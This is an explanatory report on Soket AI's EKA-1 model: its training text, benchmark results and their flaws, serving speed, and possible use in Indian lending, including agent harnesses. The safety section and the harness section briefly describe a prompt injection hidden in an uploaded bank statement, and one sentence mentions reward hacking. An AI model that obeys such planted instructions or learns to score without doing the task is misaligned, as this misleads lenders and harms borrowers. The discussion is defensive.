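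The public corpus draws on news, government releases, academic publications and the open web. It also includes specialised text on agriculture, health, education and technology, but finance is not listed. This mix suits the public-service model Soket proposed in 2025 better than a model for lenders, although general news includes some financial vocabulary. The corpus's licence bars commercial use, so a bank could not train its own product on the corpus, even though it can use EKA-1's weights commercially.

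### Where can a developer find more Indian text?

One source of Indic training text is printed material. Kunchukuttan's *The Evolving Landscape of Indic Language Pre-training Corpora* describes much of India's written heritage as "locked" in PDF files. Two collections, Sangraha and MILA, have used optical character recognition, which turns images of pages into text, to extract literary and official works from the Internet Archive. MILA also includes textbook material from school boards and the National Digital Library of India. This text is natural and often well written, but recognition errors in Indian scripts need careful cleaning.

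The other main source is synthetic text. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) argue in *BhashaKritika* that it is especially useful for languages with little text of their own. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, Nvidia made its nearly 3 trillion tokens of Indian-language text by having Google's Gemma-4-31B-it translate English documents, mostly web pages. That is more than 60 times the estimated size of Soket's public corpus, though Nvidia counted the tokens with a different tokenizer. Twelve of the languages appear in both their own scripts and Latin letters, and the ten smaller ones appear only in their own scripts. Nvidia presents the collection as a resource for other model builders, so Soket could use the text in later models if the licence permits.

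Soket previously used translated Wikipedia articles to train Pragna. But EKA-1's synthetic text isn't necessarily in Indian languages. AI developers also generate mathematics problems, code and worked solutions, which would fit Soket's aims.

For lending, the origin of the text can matter more than its language. A translated American web page may explain credit scores or bankruptcy in fluent Tamil but still describe American rules. A model trained on such pages could write a convincing letter offering a borrower a right that does not exist in India. Text written in India, even in English, would protect against this mistake better than a larger amount of translated text.

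## How well does EKA-1 perform against similar models?

In Soket AI's own comparison with seven open-weight models, EKA-1 came first on two closely related coding tests, fourth on both Indian-language tests, seventh on both mathematics tests and last on following instructions. The coding lead is doubtful because several strong rivals scored implausibly low on those tests. The evidence for its speed is better. When handling 100 simultaneous requests for very long answers, EKA-1 produced text faster than any other model Soket tested. Soket has not yet published agent or safety results, and no outside organisation appears to have tested the model in the first days after its release.

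### What do the tests ask?

Soket's comparison includes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, Sarvam AI's Sarvam-30B, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-4.7-Flash from the Chinese company Zhipu, and a model called Muse-Glimmer. Gemma is the closest match in size. Its name indicates 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, almost the same as EKA-1.

| Test | What the model has to do |
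|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics |
| MILU | Answer multiple-choice questions from Indian exams |
| XQuAD-IN | Read a passage in an Indian language and answer a question about it |
| BoolQ | Read an English passage and answer a yes-or-no question |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit |
| HumanEval | Complete a short Python function from its first line and a description |
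| MBPP | Write a short Python function from a brief description |
| HumanEval+ and MBPP+ | Solve the same coding problems, but pass many more checks |
| GSM8K | Solve school word problems that take several steps |
| MATH-500 | Solve 500 problems from school mathematics competitions |

The next table gives Soket's scores, which are percentages. The two rows at the bottom are simple averages of them.

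| Test | EKA-1 | Sarvam | Gemma | Qwen | Muse | Nemotron Nano | GPT-OSS | GLM | EKA-1's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 80.5 | 69.9 | 89.4 | 91.9 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 5th |
| MILU | 49.9 | 48.3 | 69.6 | 57.4 | 72.6 | 45.0 | 49.3 | 48.5 | 4th |
| XQuAD-IN | 86.0 | 62.6 | 89.7 | 80.2 | 90.2 | 64.2 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 4th |
| BoolQ | 82.7 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 86.8 | 88.3 | 85.4 | 75.4 | 88.1 | 6th |
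| IFEval | 72.6 | 77.1 | 94.5 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 79.5 | 83.4 | 8th |
| HumanEval | 95.1 | 84.8 | 34.8 | 85.4 | 65.2 | 74.4 | 90.9 | 41.5 | 1st |
| HumanEval+ | 89.6 | 78.0 | 33.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 71.3 | 86.0 | 40.9 | 1st |
| MBPP | 89.9 | 92.6 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 88.9 | 6th |
| MBPP+ | 75.1 | 78.8 | 82.8 | 81.7 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 8th |
| GSM8K | 92.0 | 93.8 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 94.2 | 93.6 | 87.0 | 7th |
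| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 95.2 | 90.6 | 7th |
| Average of all 11 | 82.3 | 78.8 | 78.5 | 86.0 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 81.7 | 73.6 | 3rd |
| Average without HumanEval and HumanEval+ | 80.1 | 78.2 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 7th |

EKA-1's overall rank depends heavily on HumanEval. It comes third on the average of all 11 tests, but drops to seventh without HumanEval and its stricter version, while Gemma rises from seventh to first. Without those two tests, three models average between 86 and 89, and the other five, including EKA-1, average between 78 and 81. A simple average is crude, since no user cares equally about every test, but EKA-1 seems to belong to the weaker group unless its coding lead is real.

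### Is EKA-1 really the best at coding?

Gemma's HumanEval score probably isn't a reliable measure of its coding ability. HumanEval has 164 problems, and all eight scores correspond to a whole number of solved problems, so Soket probably counted one attempt at each. EKA-1 solved 156 and Gemma only 57. But Gemma solved 361 of the 378 problems in MBPP, more than any other model. Both tests ask for short Python functions, so it would be very odd for the same model to be the best at one and the worst at the other.

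A likely explanation is that the grading software rejected correct answers because of their format. HumanEval gives the model the start of a function to complete. A model trained for conversation might instead reply "Here is the function" and write out the whole function again. If the grading software pastes this reply after the original first line, Python reports an error and the answer counts as wrong, even though the code is correct. MBPP doesn't give the model a function to continue, so this mistake can't occur there.

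Another possibility is that a low output limit cut some models off before they reached the code, since many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. Both explanations are inferences from the scores, but other figures suggest that something went wrong.

HumanEval+ applies many more checks to the same 164 problems. EKA-1's score fell from 156 to 147, Gemma's from 57 to 55, and GLM's from 68 to 67. A model that is weak at programming would normally lose a larger share of its answers under stricter checks, because its code would fail on unusual inputs, but Gemma and GLM lost a smaller share than EKA-1. They may have solved mainly the easiest problems, which would also produce small losses.

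Nvidia's tests also suggest that Soket's HumanEval scores for some rivals are too low. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports a HumanEval score of 76.9 for Lightning, a newer version of Nemotron-3-Nano, before any fine-tuning. Soket measured 74.4 for the fine-tuned Nano, although fine-tuning normally improves coding. Nvidia used a version of the test that removes the text around the code before grading it, and averaged 32 attempts per problem.

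The comparison with GPT-OSS-20B is more reliable because that model did well on both coding tests. EKA-1 solved seven more HumanEval problems than GPT-OSS (156 against 149) but six fewer MBPP problems (340 against 346). If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least seven on HumanEval between 2% and 21% of the time, depending on how many problems both missed. They are probably about equally good at writing short functions.

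EKA-1 came last on MBPP+, but it solved 284 problems to Nemotron-3-Nano's 285, so its rank is not very informative either. Gemma's lead of 29 problems is much less likely to be due to chance.

If someone ran Gemma on HumanEval and found working code in most of a few dozen rejected answers, that would show that EKA-1 came first because of how the answers were graded.

### Why do older tests separate models poorly?

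Many of the tests in Soket's comparison are now too easy to distinguish between good models. All eight models scored above 90 on MATH-500, and seven scored 92 or more on GSM8K. When models get nearly everything right, their ranking depends on a few questions, some of which may be ambiguous or have the wrong official answer.

The base versions of Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Lightning and 120-billion-parameter Super, for example, both scored 91.74 on GSM8K. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science, Lightning scored 33.3 and Super 66.2, while guessing would give about 25. Someone who looked only at GSM8K would miss that Lightning could answer few of the harder questions.

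Another problem is that HumanEval, MBPP, GSM8K and the problems in MATH-500 all date from 2021, and copies of the questions and answers have since spread across the web. Any of the eight models, including EKA-1, may have been trained on these copies and scored higher by reproducing memorized answers to problems it could not solve. Developers can't easily remove every copy, because people translate and reword the questions.

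MATH-500 is an easy test, but it still shows that EKA-1 is weaker than Gemma at mathematics. EKA-1 got 39 problems wrong and Gemma got 9 wrong, a difference too large to plausibly be luck. This matters because Soket designed EKA-1 partly for mathematics. Qwen got 11 wrong, which is too close to Gemma's result to show much about which of the two is better.

### Would reinforcement learning close the gap?

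Soket attributes EKA-1's weaker results to its lack of reinforcement learning, which most of the rival models had undergone. It makes this point about mathematics and IFEval in particular.

The explanation is plausible for those tests, since a program can score both kinds of answer. Soket also used the strict version of IFEval, which gives a model no credit for following two instructions out of three. EKA-1 failed 148 of the 541 prompts, about five times as many as Gemma. Further training could well turn many of these near misses into passes.

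Rewarding good answers is much less likely to improve EKA-1's knowledge, because a model learns most of its facts in pretraining and few from these rewards. EKA-1 is 11.4 points behind Qwen on MMLU-Redux and 22.7 points behind Muse-Glimmer on MILU. Soket would probably need more or better training text to catch up.

Since reinforcement learning usually helps with code too, the very low HumanEval scores of some rivals are even harder to take at face value.

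Soket's explanation is a reason to expect EKA-1 to improve, and it makes the results more respectable for an unfinished model. But a lender choosing a model in December 2026 can download finished rivals just as easily.

### How well does EKA-1 handle Indian languages?

EKA-1 does well at reading Indian languages but knows much less about India than the best general models of its size.

*MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge with 79,617 questions in ten Indian languages and English, covering 41 subjects. It draws on more than 1,500 competitive exams, including state exams for government jobs. One question asks which kind of waves FASTag, India's electronic toll tag, uses. Another gives a man's monthly income and savings in rupees and asks what percentages he saves and spends.

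The researchers left out questions with pictures, reading passages or more than four options. They wanted at least 100 questions per subject in each language, and where there were too few, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate some from the English set. About a quarter of all the questions are translations, but the share is under 1% for Hindi, 57% for Gujarati and 83% for Punjabi. A Punjabi score on MILU is therefore a weaker measure of knowledge found only in Punjabi sources than a Hindi score is of knowledge found only in Hindi sources.

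EKA-1's 49.9 on MILU is better than it may look, since the test is difficult, but it is still low. If every question has four options and a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, the proportion it knows is

(score − 25) / 75.

This gives 33% for EKA-1, compared with 31% for Sarvam-30B, 59% for Gemma and 63% for Muse-Glimmer. EKA-1's fourth place also makes it look slightly stronger than it is, because it is 7.5 points behind Qwen in third place, while GPT-OSS, GLM and Sarvam-30B are all no more than 1.6 points behind it.

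In 2024, GPT-4o had the highest average score, 74.7, and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 57.2. These figures are only roughly comparable with Soket's, because the same model can score differently depending on how its answers are collected. For open models, Verma and colleagues counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They had commercial models such as GPT-4o write out their answers instead.

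Training on plenty of Indian-language text doesn't seem to be enough for a high score on MILU. Sarvam AI gave a substantial part of its multilingual training budget to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, yet Sarvam-30B came seventh. Gemma and Muse-Glimmer may do better because they learned more facts overall, in any language, and can use them when they answer in Tamil or Bengali. In 2024, Verma and colleagues similarly found that general multilingual models beat models fine-tuned for particular Indian languages.

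Nvidia's experiments suggest that a good base model can improve quickly, though. Nvidia trained versions of the 30-billion-parameter Lightning on another 200 billion tokens each, with different proportions of Indian-language text. With 10% Indian text, the average on MILU and three translated tests rose from 45.5 to 63.1, and with 30% it reached 65.6. That amount of training is about 3% of EKA-1's pretraining. At the speed of Soket's final run and $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost roughly $20,000 to $40,000, excluding the cost of producing the text. Soket could try the same method, but anyone else could use it on a stronger model.

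EKA-1 did much better on XQuAD-IN, which gives the model a passage containing the answer. Its score of 86.0 is only 4.2 points below Muse-Glimmer's and 23.4 above Sarvam-30B's. Much of a lender's work is closer to this test than to MILU, since the answer is usually in the file.

Another language model graded the XQuAD-IN answers, so a correct answer in different words can still count, but the grader can make mistakes or be biased toward a certain style. Sarvam-30B's score of 62.6 is surprisingly low for a model built for Indian languages. If the grader marked Sarvam-30B down for the form of its answers, EKA-1's advantage over it would be smaller than it appears.

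Neither test requires the model to write much. A model could pick the right option in Marathi and still write an awkward letter to a borrower, so Nvidia rates fluency and the use of the right language and script separately from exam scores. MILU covers only ten of the 22 scheduled languages, omitting several including Urdu, Assamese, Bodo and Santali.

### How fast is EKA-1?

Soket measured speed with 100 simultaneous requests on two widely used inference runtimes, vLLM and SGLang. Each prompt was about 1,000 tokens long, and replies ranged from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

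Time per output token is how long each user waits for the next piece of text, and throughput is the total number of tokens the server produces per second for all users. If each of 100 users gets a new token every 25 milliseconds, each receives 40 tokens per second and the server's throughput is 4,000 tokens per second.

As the replies grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, EKA-1's time per output token rose by only 23%, thanks to its small attention cache. On this pattern, a wait of 20 milliseconds per token would become about 25. At 64,000 tokens it had the highest throughput of all the models, as a multiple of the two closest to it in design or purpose:

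| EKA-1's throughput compared with | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 3.2 times | 3.0 times |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |

Soket ran these tests on an intermediate version of EKA-1. This has little effect on the measured speed, because the amount of calculation depends on the model's design and hardly at all on its parameter values.

The choice of runtime matters more. Nemotron-3-Nano has nearly the same layout as EKA-1, yet changing the runtime almost doubled EKA-1's advantage over it, so a large part of the 2.3 probably comes from how well SGLang supports each model. The lead over Sarvam-30B is more reliable because it was similar in both runtimes. But Nvidia has worked with Sarvam to speed up Sarvam-30B on Nvidia hardware, and a lender using that tuned software might find a smaller gap than Soket did.

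Number formats also affect the result. Soket ran all the models at 16 bits per parameter except GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in a 4-bit format. The smaller format probably helped GPT-OSS because it left less data to read, but EKA-1 still beat it on the longest replies. Lenders may prefer compressed versions of all these models. Nvidia got 2.43 times as much throughput from its 120-billion-parameter Super with a 4-bit format as with 16 bits, a gain as large as many of the differences between models.

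The figures above are for short prompts and long replies, as when a model reasons at length about a difficult problem. A lender that wants a half-page summary of a 40,000-token loan file has a long prompt and a short reply. Soket tested long prompts with 1,000-token replies separately, and the multiples in the table don't apply to such tasks.

The cost of an answer depends on its length as well as the model's speed per token. If EKA-1 wrote 6,000 tokens to solve a problem that Sarvam-30B solved in 2,000, its threefold speed advantage would disappear. Cost per correct answer is more useful to a buyer because it combines speed, length and accuracy.

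A fast model can make up for some of its mistakes by trying again. Nvidia raised Super's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 62.7% to 71.9% by having several copies of the model work on the same task and then check their own results. EKA-1 could make more attempts than a slower model for the same money, but this helps only if the harness can separate good attempts from bad ones.

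### Why do the missing agent results matter?

An agent for banking or defence has to plan its work, call tools and complete a job, and Business Standard reported that EKA-1 can do this. None of the 11 tests measures these abilities, because each requires only a single answer. Evidence of them will have to come from Soket's agent results, which the company has postponed.

Good single answers don't guarantee a finished job, because mistakes add up. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, a task takes 20 steps and one mistake spoils the result. It would complete

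0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of its tasks. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so they may do better than this, but only a test with many steps can measure how much better.

Developers have several such tests. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real software project and a description of a fault in it, then runs the project's own checks on the repair. One experimental version of Nvidia's Super fixed 71% of these faults but completed only 6% of the much longer tasks in DeepSWE, so either score alone would be misleading.

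The harness also has a large effect on scores. Nvidia ran the same version of Super on SWE-bench Verified in six harnesses. It scored 71.3% in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and 48.4% in OpenAI's Codex. Further training on software projects and agent records raised the Codex score to 61.8% but barely changed the OpenHands score. Soket has yet to publish its results, and a high score in its own harness, Loop, might not carry over to the software that Pennant builds for banks.

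### What would safety tests cover?

Safety results for a language model usually show how often it helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. For an agent, developers also test whether it follows instructions placed in a document. For example, an applicant might hide a line in an uploaded bank statement instructing the model to report a higher salary. A vulnerable agent would follow that line instead of treating it as part of the file.

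The lack of safety results doesn't mean that EKA-1 is unsafe. Soket may have included examples of refusals and safe tool use in the fine-tuning. But users of the December release have to find out for themselves how the model behaves, and a bank can't assume that a model with good exam scores will resist a dishonest applicant. The missing results matter more for EKA-1 than for a model intended only for homework questions, because Soket is aiming it at sectors where people have strong reasons to attack it.

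The postponed tests may also be run on a different version of the model. Reinforcement learning changes how a model behaves, sometimes for the worse. For example, a model can learn to score well without doing the task. A lender that keeps using the December weights should not rely on safety results for a later release.

### The licence and the prospect of outside tests

Anyone with the hardware can check Soket's figures. The Apache 2.0 licence that CFi.CN reported doesn't restrict testing or publishing unfavourable results.

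A company that passes on the model has to include the licence and mark the files it has changed, but it doesn't have to publish its changes. A lender could therefore fine-tune EKA-1 on its loan files and keep the result private. The licence also grants users rights to any patents Soket holds on its contributions, but a user who sues anyone over patents in the model loses those rights.

Apache 2.0 provides the model without a warranty. If EKA-1 misreads a salary slip and the lender approves a bad loan, the licence gives the lender no claim against Soket. A bank that wanted guaranteed support or compensation would need a separate contract. CFi.CN's account is a short news item, so the bank's lawyers should read the licence that comes with the weights before relying on these terms.

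The licence gives EKA-1 no advantage over its closest Indian rival, since Sarvam AI also released Sarvam-30B under an Apache licence.

Sarvam-30B's results suggest what an outside test of EKA-1 might show. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave Sarvam-30B 12 points and Sarvam-105B 18 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several demanding tests (*Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*, 2026). Yet Sarvam-30B solved 97% of MATH-500 in Soket's comparison, so a model can evidently score high on the older tests and low on the index.

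EKA-1 beat Sarvam-30B on five of Soket's 11 tests and lost on six, so a similarly low score would not be surprising. But better training could put it well ahead. Artificial Analysis found that Sarvam's own models improved this way after Sarvam M, which Sarvam adapted from a French model, scored only 8. Running the same tests on EKA-1 before and after reinforcement learning would show how much of the gap Soket can close without starting again.

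## What would a lender use it for?

Bajaj Finance already uses other AI systems for much of the work that Pennant and Soket have in mind for EKA-1. In the year to March 2026, its software processed more than 69 million application documents, and voice and text bots handled 65% of its customer service. EKA-1 could take over some of this reading and writing, and could prepare loan applications for a credit officer to decide. No lender has yet reported using EKA-1.

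### What does Bajaj Finance already do with AI?

Bajaj Finance's AI programme, FinAI, covers sales, customer service, marketing and file processing. NDTV quoted Rajeev Jain as saying, "We are not testing AI." The parent company, Bajaj Finserv, reports that conversational AI helped Bajaj Finance pay out ₹5,520 crore (about $590 million) in loans that year, and that software turned customers' speech into data 52 million times.

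The software read more than one document for each of the year's 52 million new loans, so automated reading is already routine. The loans that conversational AI helped to make equal only about 1% of Bajaj Finance's ₹509,975 crore of loans under management, as reported in Bajaj Finserv's *FY2026*, although that total includes loans from earlier years. Bajaj Finance might have made many of the AI-assisted loans through its staff anyway.

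Some uses would be too expensive without AI. Outlook Business' *From Call Centres to Credit Underwriting* reports that Bajaj Finance used AI to listen to 20 million calls and made 100,000 new offers to customers as a result. Jain said the company had lacked the information for these offers. At one offer for every 200 calls, the offers would hardly cover the cost of having people listen to them all. NDTV reported a plan to use AI on 100 million calls by the following year.

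Bajaj Finance runs most of this on other companies' servers. Its *FINAI Transformation* lists Microsoft's cloud for most AI work and Google's for voice and data. Jain wants to run Soket's models within Bajaj Finance's own infrastructure, which would be a considerable change unless he counts rented cloud servers as part of that.

### How much have other lenders saved?

Two other Indian financial companies reported or forecast large financial gains from AI around the time of Soket's funding round. Aditya Birla Capital, a lending and insurance group, announced ₹120 crore in "cost savings and avoidance" for April to September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Aditya Birla Capital reports ₹120 crore in AI-led cost savings* (2026). Axis Bank hopes AI will add about ₹1,000 crore to its profit before tax, according to Business Standard's *Axis Bank eyes margin recovery from Q4FY27, ₹1,000 crore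 in AI-led savings* (2026).

| Company | Amount | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajaj Finance | ₹5,520 crore | Loans paid out with the help of conversational AI | Paid out in the year to March 2026 |
| Aditya Birla Capital | ₹120 crore | Costs it cut plus costs it avoided | Reported for half a year |
| Axis Bank | About ₹1,000 crore | Extra profit before tax, or equivalent savings | A potential gain |

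An avoided cost is harder to verify than a reduction in existing spending. Suppose a company handles 30% more calls with the same staff and counts as savings the salaries of the 50 people it would otherwise have hired. The saving depends on whether it would have hired them. Aditya Birla Capital did not separate avoided costs from spending reductions in the total that Business Standard reported.

The company also said that AI cut the time needed to prepare a credit assessment memorandum, the document that sets out the case for or against a loan, by 63%, from four hours to 15 minutes. Those figures are inconsistent, because the times given amount to a cut of about 94%. Either cut would be useful, but a lender would need to know which is right before planning its staffing.

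Many of the clearest gains come from phone calls. Aditya Birla's asset management business reported that an AI call costs 84% less than a human one. Axis Bank's call centre costs have fallen by about half, and the brokerage Motilal Oswal said an AI call costs nearly a tenth as much as one by a human agent.

EKA-1 could provide only part of a voice bot, which needs one program to turn speech into text, a language model to generate a reply, and another program to speak it. A lender using EKA-1 as the language model would still need to buy or build the two speech programs.

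### Which tasks do Pennant and Soket have in mind?

The companies' plans cover six kinds of work. The examples in the middle column of this table are illustrative, because the companies have not described their planned agents in detail.

| Task | What a language model could do | What other companies report |
|---|---|---|
| KYC | Compare a customer's details across several papers | Axis Bank: about 43% fewer failures to get repeat KYC checks right first time |
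| Onboarding | Find a missing document and ask for it | Aditya Birla Capital: chatbots that assist sales staff |
| Collections | Summarise an overdue account and draft a reminder | Aditya Birla Capital: voice assistance helped cut failed payments by 20% |
| Compliance | Check a call transcript against the lender's rules | Aditya Birla's asset manager: AI for risk monitoring and audit |
| Fraud detection | Compare a stated employer with the salary payments in a bank statement | Aditya Birla's life insurer: AI checks for fraud risk |
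| Document processing | Find dates, names and amounts | Aditya Birla Housing Finance: more than 280,000 documents |

The KYC figure comes from Motilal Oswal and the others from Aditya Birla Capital. The results show that lenders find these tasks worth automating, but they are little evidence of how well EKA-1 would do them.

### A loan application in two languages

Suppose a man named Gopal applies for a loan to buy a scooter. He uploads an English driving licence, a voter card in Tamil and six months of bank statements. EKA-1 works with text, so another program has to extract the text from the scans first. A cautious lender could divide the work like this:

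| Stage | What the model reads | Tool it calls | What the software logs | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the papers | The application form | Text recognition | Scans and extracted text | If a scan is unreadable |
| Check identity | Names, birth dates and addresses | Lookup of the licence number | Each comparison and its result | If the details differ |
| Check credit history | Past loans and missed payments | Credit bureau query | Gopal's consent and the bureau's report | If the report may concern someone else |
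| Check income | Bank statements | Calculation program | The program and its totals | If the totals don't match |
| Write the assessment | Results of the other checks | Memorandum template | The draft and a page reference for each figure | Whether to lend |
| Write to Gopal | The decision and the reasons | Messaging system | The final letter and who approved it | Whether the Tamil letter is correct |

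A language model could help most with the identity check. The licence has "Gopal" and the voter card has கோபால். Tamil uses the same letter for the sounds *k* and *g*, so a program that converts the name letter by letter may produce "Kopal" and report a mismatch. A model trained on enough Tamil should recognise the two as the same name. But Gopal is a common name, so the software also has to compare the birth dates and addresses.

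If the licence has an address in Chennai and the voter card has one in Madurai, the papers alone don't show where he lives now. The model should ask him or pass the question to an employee. A guess would put an unverified address into the loan file, and the lender might later send payment reminders there.

For the bank statements, the model should write a short program or call an existing one rather than add up dozens of payments itself. The software can then test whether it has read every line correctly:

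opening balance + deposits − withdrawals = closing balance.

If text recognition misread a salary of ₹28,000 as ₹23,000, the two sides would differ by ₹5,000. This test requires no language model and almost no computing power.

The credit officer then receives a memo with the figures and their page references. Aditya Birla Capital says it can now prepare this kind of memo in 15 minutes. The officer can open the page with the salary payments instead of reading the whole file. The officer makes the decision under their own login.

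### What does the harness do in this example?

The harness runs the tools and controls what the model can do. To get Gopal's credit history, the model writes a request in a set format. The harness checks that he has consented, sends the query to the credit bureau, stores the report and gives it to the model. It then runs the model again, and repeats this process until the memorandum is finished or it reaches a step limit.

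*Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University, describes much the same division of work, in which the model proposes an action and the harness determines whether it happens. For instance, if a hidden line in a bank statement leads the model to try to approve the loan, the attempt fails as long as the harness gives it no tool for doing so.

A model also keeps no memory between calls (Grootendorst, 2026, *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*), so the harness has to store the session and build each new prompt from it. This becomes difficult when a file is long. EKA-1 accepts up to 65,536 tokens, so a 40,000-token loan file leaves about 25,000 for instructions, tool results and the model's output.

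When space runs out, many harnesses replace older text with a summary (compaction). If the summary of Gopal's file left out the second address, the memorandum might not mention it either. *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) gives a programming example in which the timing of compaction determined whether an agent finished building a server. Wang and Akella ran each setup only once, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is. A lender can reduce the risk by keeping names, dates and unresolved questions in a separate table that the harness never summarises.

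The log matters when someone disputes the decision. InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness* (2026) describes a harness from the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses an append-only log, which lets software add entries but not change old ones. With such a log, an auditor could see which documents the model read, what the bureau returned and whether the officer changed the draft. The log wouldn't fully explain why the model wrote a particular sentence, but it would let the auditor check that sentence against the evidence.

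### Loop and Soket Console

Soket's harness, Loop, is open source, so Pennant's programmers can inspect it and add a bank's permissions and approval steps. Business Standard described Loop as "trained for long-running agentic tasks". A harness is normally ordinary software that isn't trained, so this may mean Soket trained a model to work with it. The same report called Soket Console the company's developer platform. Such platforms usually let programmers test a model, connect their own software to it and track their usage.

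Neither Business Standard's report nor Pennant's press release explains how Loop restricts tools, what it logs or how it requests human approval, which are probably the first things a bank would examine. A bank would also want to know whether it can run Soket Console on its own machines.

Loop is useful to Soket but probably not a lasting advantage. Grootendorst and a co-author built a teaching harness with only about 600 lines of code. Harnesses for real work are much larger because they need safeguards, better memory and a way to resume tasks, but lenders can already choose from several open-source ones. Pennant could run EKA-1 in one of those or write its own. Pennant's knowledge of banks' approval rules may be worth more than the basic loop that runs the model.

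### How do small errors add up?

If errors are independent, an agent that gets 95% of its steps right would finish about 36% of its 20-step tasks without a mistake. The table shows the same calculation for more reliable agents.

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all 20 are right | Applications with an error, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 332 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 95 |
| 99.95% | 99% | 10 |

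An agent that is right 98% of the time would still make a mistake in about a third of applications. Even at the accuracy in the last row, a lender with 50 million new loans a year would have half a million faulty files.

The simplest remedy is to give the model fewer steps. The lender already knows that it needs text recognition, a licence lookup and a credit report, so ordinary software can run these in a fixed order. If that leaves the model with 5 steps instead of 20, its chance of getting everything right rises to

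0.98⁵ ≈ 90%.

This improves the result as much as cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.5% would, without a better model.

Automatic checks also help. Suppose a check after each of the 20 steps finds 80% of the errors and an employee corrects them. The error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the share of applications with no errors rises from 67% to 92%.

But checks also stop correct work. If each check wrongly flags 3% of correct steps, about 61% of applications would have at least one flag, and employees would have to review them all. A lender could easily lose much of the time it saves on reading documents to false alarms. The balance test for bank statements is valuable because it rarely flags a statement that the software has read correctly.

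A credit officer can catch some of the remaining errors. Catching half would cut faulty applications from 77 per 1,000 to about 38. But officers who approve hundreds of tidy memorandums may stop looking closely. The lender could check for this by putting known mistakes into a few practice files and counting how many the officers find.

Real errors are not fully independent. One blurred scan may cause four mistakes in the same file, leaving more of the other files correct than the formula predicts. But if the model misreads a common Tamil abbreviation, it may make the same mistake in thousands of files. A good average could hide this kind of problem, so a lender should check errors separately for each language and type of document.

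### How well do agents handle financial work?

AI agents did poorly on financial research in 2025. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 537 expert-written questions about American companies' filings and let them search the web and the official filings database. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly at an average cost of $3.79 per question, or about $8.10 per correct answer.

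Models have improved a lot since then, so the reported accuracy is out of date. The questions were harder than checking a licence, since some required financial modelling. But as in loan work, an agent had to find the right figures in long documents before it could calculate anything.

Business Standard reported in November 2026 that KPMG found agents asked better questions than human auditors in a trial, and that JPMorgan and Hyundai Card were testing agents that can carry out currency trades. Asking questions is the safer use, because an agent that moves money can cause a loss with one mistake. An agent that asks Gopal's credit officer about the second address can be helpful even if its own answers are often wrong.

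### Is Jain right about cost?

The 2025 price of $3.79 (about ₹350) per question supports Jain's argument that lenders need cheaper models. At that price, asking one question about each of 50 million small consumer loans would cost roughly ₹1,760 crore, about 9% of Bajaj Finance's annual profit.

A small model can be far cheaper. If EKA-1 produced 2,000 tokens per second in total on an H100 that costs ₹153 an hour, the estimated price without a subsidy, its output would cost about ₹21 per million tokens. An application that needs 20,000 tokens of output would cost less than half a rupee. Allowing ten times as much for reading the file, repeated attempts and idle hours gives about ₹4 per application, or ₹20 crore for 50 million applications. The real cost could be several times higher or lower, but it would still be a small fraction of the 2025 price.

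At that level, employees' time matters more than the model's efficiency. If a credit officer costs ₹300 an hour, a 15-minute review costs ₹75. Halving the cost of the model would save ₹2, while shortening the review by one minute would save ₹5. A rival model that cost ₹12 per application would still be the better choice if its greater accuracy saved the officer two minutes.

Efficiency matters more where no employee reviews each result. Saving one rupee per call on 100 million calls would save ₹10 crore. A low price also makes it practical to have EKA-1 read Gopal's papers three times and send them to an employee only if the results differ, although the model may make the same mistake all three times.

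Jain's argument is sound for high-volume work, but it also applies to other small open models. For loan applications, EKA-1 would also have to be accurate enough to reduce the time people spend checking its output. Soket's postponed agent results would give a first indication of whether it is.

### Has any lender put EKA-1 to work?

By early December 2026, no lender, including Bajaj Finance, had reported using EKA-1. The uses listed in Pennant's press release are all plans. Bajaj Finance's AI results for the year to March 2026 came before MeitY unveiled the model, and neither Aditya Birla Capital nor Axis Bank credited its gains to EKA-1.

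Soket may be running unpaid trials with its partners in banking and financial technology, which CFi.CN did not name. Document processing would be a sensible first trial for Bajaj Finance. If the lender has kept the corrected results for even a few thousand of the 69 million documents it processed, it could run EKA-1 on the same text and compare its answers with those results, without affecting borrowers.

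## Does a lender need an Indian model to keep control of its data?

No, a lender can keep control of its data by running an American or Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, just as it can with EKA-1. Indian rules restrict where lenders may keep some customer data and hold them responsible for the results of any model they use, but none of the main rules requires an Indian model. The better reasons to prefer one are future supply, access to the developer and the cost of processing Indian languages.

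### Which rules are binding?

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, regulates banks and non-bank lenders such as Bajaj Finance. It issues directions, which lenders must follow, and guidance, which has less legal force.

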